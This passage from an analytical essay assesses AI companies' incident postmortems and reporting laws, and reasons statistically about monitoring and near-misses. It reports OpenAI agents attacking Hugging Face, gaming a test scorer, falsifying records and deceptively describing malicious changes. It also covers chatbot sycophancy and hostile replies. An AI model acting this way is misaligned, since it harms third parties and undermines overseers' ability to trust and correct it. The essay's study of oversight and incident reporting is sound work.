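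| Timeline | Weak: covers "the first seven days" | Weak: "last week's" update | Good: dates from rollout to rollback | Good: times of the update and the suspension |
| Impact | Missing; an approval rate instead | Weak: possible distress, no numbers | Partial: kinds of harm, no numbers | Partial: duration, no known count |
| Detection | Partial: credits users' feedback | Missing | Partial: the day, but not the signal | Partial: the morning, but not the signal |
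| Contributing causes | Partial: two mechanisms | Partial: too much short-term feedback | Good: training, tests and the launch decision | Good on instructions, weak on the model |
| What nearly stopped it | Missing | Missing | Partial: testers' doubts | None known |
| Corrective actions | Vague: tools under consideration | Vague: "refining", "expanding" | Mixed: some are checkable | Fairly specific: old code removed, new prompt to be published |
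| Owners and dates | Missing | Missing | Missing | None known |

Microsoft's low marks are partly because it wrote a product update rather than a postmortem. The post had sections on sports scores, slow loading and requests to book flights through Bing, and it treated the hostile replies as one issue under the heading "Chat". The only planned change it quantified was giving the model four times as much source material for some factual queries, such as requests for figures from financial reports. But Microsoft published no fuller account that week, and the post did not mention the threats that newspapers had reported.

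Simon Willison reviewed both of OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o. He called the first, published on 29 April, "relatively thin" and thought its presence on the company's news site was more notable than its content. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied that its fix included removing the instruction to match the user's "vibe", so Willison wrote that he had decided to believe it did. Google warns that the longer people wait for an explanation, the more they fill the gap with their own guesses. When OpenAI published its longer account on 2 May, Willison was "delighted" and compared it to a good outage postmortem.

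His praise is deserved, because OpenAI explained how it trains and tests its models, which it had little obligation to do, and volunteered the embarrassing fact that it had overruled its testers. xAI's thread is stronger in one respect because, as Willison records, it quoted the sentences xAI blamed, so anyone could judge whether they would plausibly cause Grok's behavior. OpenAI named its new reward signal but gave no weights or examples.

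### Harm, warnings and unfinished actions

None of the four documents estimates how many people the failure harmed. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but did not say how often. Google advises that a well-informed estimate is better than none, because a team has to measure a problem to know whether it has fixed it.

OpenAI could have used a random sample to estimate how many conversations contained something dangerous, such as approval for stopping medication. Suppose that one in 10,000 did. A random sample of 100,000 conversations from those five days would contain about ten, which gives a 95% range for the true rate of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000. That is precise enough to distinguish thousands of cases from millions. A model could screen the sample first, but people would have to read whatever it flagged,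 because at a rate this low false alarms would far outnumber real cases. Four months later OpenAI did measure sycophancy in a random sample of real answers, to show that GPT-5 was better. Counting the people who acted on a bad answer is harder, and OpenAI would have needed to contact users or wait for reports.

OpenAI disclosed more about overruled warnings than the other companies did, but described them in very mild terms. It didn't say that the team responsible for tone had discussed sycophancy by name, which readers learned months later from a New York Times investigation. Microsoft's post doesn't mention the complaints from its Indian trial. The omission may be innocent, since the executive in charge apparently didn't know of them, but Microsoft also left them out of later posts about the chat limits.

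The third gap is whether the companies did what they promised. OpenAI listed its changes under six headings, one beginning with "Improve" and another with "Better", the sort of wording that Google's engineers send back. It named no owner or deadline for any of the changes, and outsiders have had to reconstruct its progress from system cards and release notes. xAI's promise to publish its prompts was easier to check, because anyone could look on GitHub.

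### Would stricter demands discourage candour?

The main reply to these complaints is that the companies published the posts voluntarily, and that if critics punish a company for what it admits, the next company will admit less. There is evidence for this, since Mowshowitz drew much of his case against OpenAI from OpenAI's own post, while Microsoft's uninformative post gave critics little to quote. A company that expects lawsuits also has a reason to say as little as possible about who was hurt. Google's rule against blaming individual employees is based on the same reasoning, that people disclose less when they expect to be punished for it.

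But companies that disclose voluntarily also choose which incidents to explain. All the chatbot posts dealt with failures that the public already knew about, so the companies could no longer stay silent. The record is worse for incidents the public did not know about. OpenAI said nothing about its agents' posts on a German wiki until outside researchers had found them, and Microsoft confirmed the Indian trials only after someone had linked to the forum thread.

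Google's engineers handle this by deciding in advance which events require a postmortem. According to Google, common triggers include a rollback, a fault visible to users beyond a set threshold, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand. Any of the chatbot episodes would have met at least one of these. If a similar rule required companies to publish their postmortems, they could no longer choose which incidents to disclose, but they would face no added punishment for candour. The reply is therefore a weak objection to such a rule. It is a stronger objection to demands for names, or for admissions that a court could use. A company could still comply with the rule by publishing a bland postmortem.

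### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI accepted some outside scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In updates to a notice on its website, OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of the intrusion, and that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

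Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test whether anything important was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They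 concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Readers of the chatbot postmortems could not make this kind of check.

The investigation changed the picture of the attack. It had involved about 700 agents, where people had previously believed that there were one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also found that the agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which pushed agents towards cheating. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that an agent had falsified, though all the cases the team found were small trials. (OpenAI published its report at the same time and had drawn on METR's work, so it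 isn't possible to say exactly which findings would have come out anyway.)

However, OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with over a hundred in the private one. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

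The team could not run the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they had no evidence to the contrary. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights that might have let them alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents made important changes but can't rule it out.

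The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

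The worry about candour also affected the investigators. METR discloses in a footnote that it was aware a harsh report might deter companies from inviting researchers in, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but unlike an accident board, it needs an invitation to investigate the next incident.

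METR could therefore check the account of what the agents did, but not the account of what OpenAI did. For that, readers depend on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and on the advisers it hired. The report disclosed awkward facts, including warning signs from weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its corrective actions are also more precise than those of 2025. CyberScoop reports that staff are to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and that the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. These details let anyone check whether OpenAI had kept its promises when another agent broke its limits on 20 September. The alert arrived in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed.

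According to The Decoder's summary, METR says that investigators in a fuller inquiry should be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour.

### What California requires

California has required some incident reports since 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect, as Goodwin (2025) notes. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

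- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

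A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or one of a few listed crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Even if Bing Chat's model exceeded that threshold, its threats would not be reportable, because they injured nobody and deceived no developer. If they had been reportable, the duty would have fallen on OpenAI, which trained the model, not on Microsoft, which released it to the public.

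The GPT-4o update would not qualify either, however many people it harmed. If its flattery had led 60 people to kill themselves, the harm would pass the threshold of 50, but the model would not have done anything the law lists. The crimes it lists are murder, assault, extortion and theft, and encouraging suicide is a separate crime in California. A lawyer might argue "loss of control", which the law does not define, but OpenAI was able to withdraw the model within about a day of deciding to.

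Grok's posts of July 2025 fall outside the law for similar reasons. Critics had complained about this sort of gap before the law took effect, objecting that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and the perpetuation of racism and sexism (CalMatters, 2025).

The attack on Hugging Face did not qualify under California's AI safety law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The clause on deception arguably came close to applying, because the agents had faked records to fool a scorer, but that clause also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first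 rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the narrower version a mistake.

The public would also learn little from a reportable incident. The official form must cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It need not cover causes, numbers affected or corrective actions, so it would score below OpenAI's post of 2 May. Developers and the public can file reports through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES will publish only anonymised, combined information, once a year from 2027.

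### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet require any reports. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 targeted harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. To the extent that its definitions follow California's, it will also exclude the Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok episodes.

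The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026.

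A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to mental or physical health, starting when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security.

| If it happened today | California | New York | European Union |
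|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostile replies | No | Not yet in force | Probably not, as no serious harm is known |
| The GPT-4o update | No | Not yet in force | Only if OpenAI linked it to a death or serious harm to health |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | No | Not yet in force | Arguable, under fundamental rights |

GPT-4o is the hardest of these cases to judge. Flattering users is not in itself a serious incident. OpenAI would have to file a report once it knew, for example, that a user was in hospital and had good reason to connect this with the chatbot. But in April 2025, its investigators were not yet looking for signs of psychological distress in conversations. A company in that position could report nothing and still comply with the rule, because it had not found the people who were harmed.

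xAI and a regulator could disagree about whose obligations Grok's posts breached. EU law requires member states to punish public incitement to racial hatred and large platforms to deal with illegal content. xAI could argue that neither duty binds a model's developer. A regulator could answer that the definition includes indirect effects and that the model wrote the posts.

California may widen its law to cover other kinds of incidents. In August 2026 OpenAI called for a requirement that developers monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. The requirement would address the Hugging Face attack, but not a chatbot that flatters or abuses its users. The law's annual review won't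 fill that gap, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of an incident.

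## What a quickly reversed failure says about the safeguards

Even a law that made companies report every known incident would leave outsiders guessing about the ones companies hadn't detected. How strongly a quick reversal suggests that a company's other safeguards are good depends on how likely that reversal would have been if those safeguards were poor.

### How much one caught failure proves

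Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has one of two monitoring systems and outsiders can't tell which. Broad monitoring catches 90% of conspicuous failures and 90% of quiet ones within a week. Headline monitoring relies mostly on public complaints, and catches 95% of conspicuous failures but only 10% of quiet ones. An outsider starts by giving each system a 50% chance.

The company then catches a conspicuous failure within a week. The chance of this was 90% with broad monitoring and 95% with headline monitoring, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the old odds of broad monitoring, 1:1, by this ratio gives new odds of 0.947:1. The probability of broad monitoring has only moved from 50% to about 49%, so the outsider has learned almost nothing. If the company had caught a quiet failure, the ratio would have been 0.90/0.10, or 9, and the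 probability would have risen to 90%.

| Within a week, the company | Chance with broad monitoring | Chance with headline monitoring | Likelihood ratio | Probability of broad monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a conspicuous failure | 90% | 95% | 0.947 | 49% |
| Catches a quiet failure | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Misses a quiet failure | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

The first result falls below 50% only because the invented figures make headline monitoring slightly better at catching conspicuous failures. If both systems caught 95% of them, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, and even a hundred quick catches would not change the odds.

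A defender of the company could fairly object that headline monitoring is already an achievement, since some companies ignore complaints. If a negligent company catches only 30% of conspicuous failures within a week, a quick catch favours broad monitoring over negligence by three to one, which moves even odds to a 75% probability of broad monitoring. A quick catch is therefore decent evidence against negligence, but it doesn't help much with the harder question of whether a company that responds to scandals also finds the failures that cause none.

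In 2026, OpenAI missed one quiet failure, the Medicare access, and caught another, the agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring between the two, so it makes more sense to read them as a sign of improvement than to average them, even though they would cancel out exactly with the table's figures.

One can also learn something from the mix of failures that a company catches. Suppose half of all failures are quiet. With broad monitoring, about half of the caught failures will be quiet too, while with headline monitoring about 90% will be conspicuous (47.5 out of every 52.5). A list of five caught failures, all conspicuous, would then be about 19 times likelier with headline monitoring. It would be a mistake to apply this to Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok, though, because people discuss those episodes precisely because they were conspicuous. A company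 that found many quiet failures and told nobody would also have the same public list as one that found none. (This gives a company with good monitoring a selfish reason to publish its dull failures.)

### What an escaped failure proves about prevention

The strength of prevention needs a separate calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strong prevention lets 10% of bad updates reach users and weak prevention lets through 50%. If a bad update reaches users, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2, which lowers a 50% probability that prevention is strong to about 17%. Withdrawing the update within a day doesn't bring the probability back to 50%, because the speed is evidence about other safeguards. It might raise the probability a little if companies that are good at correction also tend to be good at prevention, which is plausible but would need evidence.

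A better reply from the company's defender is that the 17% depends on how the outsider learned about the update. The figure is right if the outsider picks a particular bad update in advance and then learns that it got through. Usually, though, outsiders learn only that at least one bad update got through over some longer period. If the company produced 20 bad updates in that time, even strong prevention would have let at least one out with a probability of 88% (1 − 0.9^20), and weak prevention almost certainly would have. The ratio of those probabilities is about 0.88, so a 50% chance that prevention is strong falls only to 47%. With four bad updates, it would fall to 27%.

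Choosing between these figures requires knowing how many bad updates the company stopped, which companies seldom disclose. OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public example of a stopped release.

OpenAI admitted that it lacked a relevant test for the GPT-4o update and overruled its testers. These admissions are far more direct evidence of how well its safeguards prevented failures than the update's release.

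### Estimating the failures nobody has found

A company that knows of ten failures can't tell from that count whether it has found 90% of about 11 or 10% of 100. The trend in the count isn't much more informative, because the company will find more incidents if it searches its old logs, even if its models behave no worse than before, and fewer if it stops looking.

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. In principle, this capture–recapture method can also estimate the total number of failures, provided that two channels detect them independently and each failure is equally easy to find.

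Suppose a company's internal monitoring finds 20 failures in a year, its users find 15, and five failures are found by both. Monitoring found a third of the failures that users found. If it also finds a third of all failures, the total is 60 (20 × 15/5). Monitoring and users together found 30 different failures (20 + 15 − 5), so another 30 would remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. With four shared failures, the estimated total would be 75, and with six it would be 50.

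The larger problem is that some failures are harder to find than others. In the following invented case, monitoring and users each find half of the conspicuous failures, but monitoring finds only one in seven of the quiet ones and users find one in twelve.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Internal monitoring finds | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Users find | 8 | 7 | 15 |
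| Both find | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither finds | 4 | 66 | 70 |

The company sees the same 20, 15 and 5 as before and again estimates a total of 60 failures. The actual total is 100, so 70 remain unseen rather than 30. The estimate is too low because the users' 15 are not a typical sample. More than half of them are conspicuous, and monitoring is good at finding conspicuous failures, so it finds a third of what users find but only a fifth of all failures.

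The company could do better by estimating each kind of failure separately. That gives 16 conspicuous failures (8 × 8/4) and 84 quiet ones (12 × 7/1), which are the correct numbers. In practice, though, the second figure would be unreliable because it depends on a single failure that both channels detected. If they had both detected two, the estimate would have been 42, and if there had been no overlap, the company couldn't have calculated one at all. Estimates of this kind also leave out any failures that neither channel can ever detect.

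The estimate of unseen failures can also be too high. If users notice rude answers and monitoring detects odd network traffic, the two will rarely find the same failure. For chatbots, however, the two channels aren't independent, because developers monitor partly by reading user complaints. This makes the overlap larger than it should be and the estimate too low.

A company could attempt the calculation only if it recorded who found each failure. Outsiders can't attempt it because OpenAI and xAI left that detail out of their postmortems. A more reliable method is for the company to plant known faults in its systems and count how many its monitoring catches. The company then knows the true total, though only for the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to plant.

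### How people read near-misses

Few people do this arithmetic when a crisis ends well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, and also NASA employees and contractors, rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They define near-misses as events where chance played a role in averting failure. The manager with the near-miss got ratings similar to those of the successful one, and only the manager whose project failed got significantly different ratings.

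In a second set of studies, participants chose between options that differed in risk. According to captions in Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement, participants in one experiment saw failure data, but only some also received a paragraph about near-misses. People with near-miss information perceived less risk and tended to choose the riskier option.

Someone who doesn't know how dangerous a situation is can reasonably treat each near miss as slight evidence that it's safer than it seemed. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of how likely failure was. They suspect that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

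Later work by Dillon, Tinsley and others extended the finding to natural hazards. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes studies in which both risk professionals and members of the public made less cautious decisions about flood insurance or hurricane evacuation after a near-miss. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* reports that residents who came through California's 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake without much damage tended to conclude that later threats would also be limited.

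A public rollback isn't a pure near-miss, because the failure did reach users, but it often contains one. With GPT-4o, the lucky part was that the flattery was clumsy. A product team told before its next launch that the last bad update was rolled back in five days is in much the same position as the participants who got the extra paragraph.

One likely cause of the effect is outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. The classic experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. He or his doctor decided to go ahead, and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the same decision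 about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations better when the operation had succeeded, which is a large difference. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64, but the margin of error (0.21 to 1.08) was wide enough that the true effect in this group could be small.

Outcome bias also affects the critics. People who condemn OpenAI for overruling its testers know how the launch turned out, but OpenAI didn't when it made the decision.

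Near-misses don't make people complacent in every study. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a game. In each of 400 rounds, players chose a house in one of three villages. One village was safe, and in the other two, players lost many points if a disaster hit their house. Near-misses made players slightly more careful. When a disaster hit neighbouring houses but spared the player's own, the share of players who moved house in the next round rose by 14 percentage points in the village with rare, large disasters and by 8 in the village with frequent, small ones. When the player's own house was hit, the share rose by 53 and 45 percentage points respectively. A disaster in a village where the player wasn't living made no detectable difference.

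The results may differ because the game marked the ruined houses next door in black, so players were unlikely to mistake the escape for a success, whereas Dillon and Tinsley's project manager had only a mission that ended well. Later near-miss research draws a similar distinction. People who see an escape as proof that the system is resilient take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take precautions. If that's right, the wording of a postmortem matters, because "we fixed it in 24 hours" suggests resilience, while "our tests would have let this run for months if the flattery had been subtler" suggests a near disaster.

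Some people in a company may take the first view and others the second. An article on PreventionWeb describes it as an open question which kind of experience dominates when people with each kind make a decision together. The question matters for launch meetings, where a tester who nearly stopped the last bad release may be deciding alongside an executive who remembers how quickly the company fixed it.

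A survey of agricultural students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, also suggests that close calls don't make people complacent. Of the 106 students who had a close call in the past year, between 78% and 91%, depending on the type of risk, reported a higher perception of risk. The survey can't establish that the close calls were the cause, since students who do more dangerous work will have more close calls and more reason to worry.

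Four studies in Kirshner (2021), *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, give some independent support to the original finding. Kirshner attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, in which people attend to the details of one case and forget how often such cases go wrong. In his studies, people who were thinking more abstractly judged the manager behind a near-miss more harshly. He relies on the theory that distance, for instance in time, makes people think more abstractly. In a large later test by many laboratories, *effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, distance in time had an effect of only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study of that effect. This weakens Kirshner's explanation more than his observation that near-misses can lead people to take risks.

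How well an organisation learns from near-misses depends partly on its leaders. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* summarises research which found that NASA recorded near-misses better, and used them to improve its operations, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, launched in a period when NASA recorded few near-misses.

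None of the participants in these studies were deciding whether to release a language model, and most were volunteers with little at stake. The research gives a reason to suspect that a string of successful rollbacks leads a company to take more risks than it should, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Users as a detection channel

In the calculations so far, public complaints count as a poor substitute for monitoring. Advocates of iterative deployment can reply that complaints are a legitimate kind of monitoring, which medicine also depends on. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a drug trial with 3,000 patients. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors and patients after they approve a drug, and people don't generally take this as proof that drug testing has failed.

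The comparison works well for failures that are rare, easy to recognise and unwelcome to the people who encounter them. A fault that affected one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have reached 500 people a week. No test before release could reliably have found it, but some of those people would have complained.

Drug safety also shows where reports fall short. In the early 1960s doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severe limb malformations, which were otherwise so rare that a cluster of cases stood out. The harm from the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was harder to detect. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are common among older people, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the painkiller. It took controlled trials to establish the risk, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, five years after its approval. Much of the harm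 that a flattering chatbot can do is similarly hard to detect. People often leave their partners or start hopeless businesses, so when someone does so after a week of agreeable advice, there is little reason to suspect the chatbot.

Patients also usually want to get rid of a side effect, whereas users often like sycophantic answers and so don't report them. The same problem arose with addictive painkillers, which many patients wanted to keep taking. Other failures harm people who aren't using the product, such as the owners of a server that an AI agent has entered.

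A drug company has to pass reports of serious side effects to a regulator, whose staff can compare them with reports about other drugs, whereas a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer goes only to the company that made the chatbot. Most importantly, drug regulators use these reports to supplement trials that can block a drug's approval. Sycophancy was a well-known side effect of training on users' approval, and a drug manufacturer couldn't skip testing for a well-known side effect on the grounds that patients would report it.

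### What a reversal can undo

A second reply is that speed matters more than detecting every fault, because a company that reverses its mistakes quickly keeps the harm small. This is true of harm that builds up steadily. If a bug spoils the same number of answers each day, a company that removes it after five days instead of 30 prevents five-sixths of the damage. Most of the harm from the faults in Claude's servers in 2025 built up this way, as did most of the harm from GPT-4o's flattery.

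A quick reversal does little to limit harm that happens once and lasts. If an agent publishes something dangerous in its first minute online, a fix after an hour is not much better than a fix after a month. Withdrawing a model doesn't help someone who has already stopped taking their medication on its advice, unless the company also finds and contacts them. Thalidomide's West German manufacturer withdrew the drug within two weeks of a paediatrician's warning in November 1961, which was fast by most standards. But the drug had been on sale for four years, and thousands of children were born with injuries that withdrawing it could not repair.

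Being able to reverse mistakes quickly can also lead a company to make more of them. If fast rollbacks halve the harm from each bad update, but the company feels safer and releases three times as many bad updates, the total harm rises by half. No figures show whether anything like this has happened at an AI company, but the near-miss experiments make it a reasonable worry.

The favourable reading is strongest when it treats a fast rollback as evidence only of how well a company corrects failures. Replacing a model for hundreds of millions of people in about 24 hours requires a working earlier version, engineers who can switch to it safely, and an executive willing to admit an embarrassing mistake. Suppose a company that is good at correction manages this 90% of the time and one that is poor at it manages 40%. If we initially give the company a 50% chance of being good at correction, one fast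 rollback raises that to 69%, and a second raises it to 84%.

The quick rollback of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 is evidence about how OpenAI would handle similar cases. The press was mocking the model and many users wanted the update gone, so meeting its technical duty also served OpenAI's commercial interest. A fault that users like is a harder test of the safeguards, because the company has to take away something popular. When subscribers protested at the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI brought it back, even though it was more sycophantic than its replacement.
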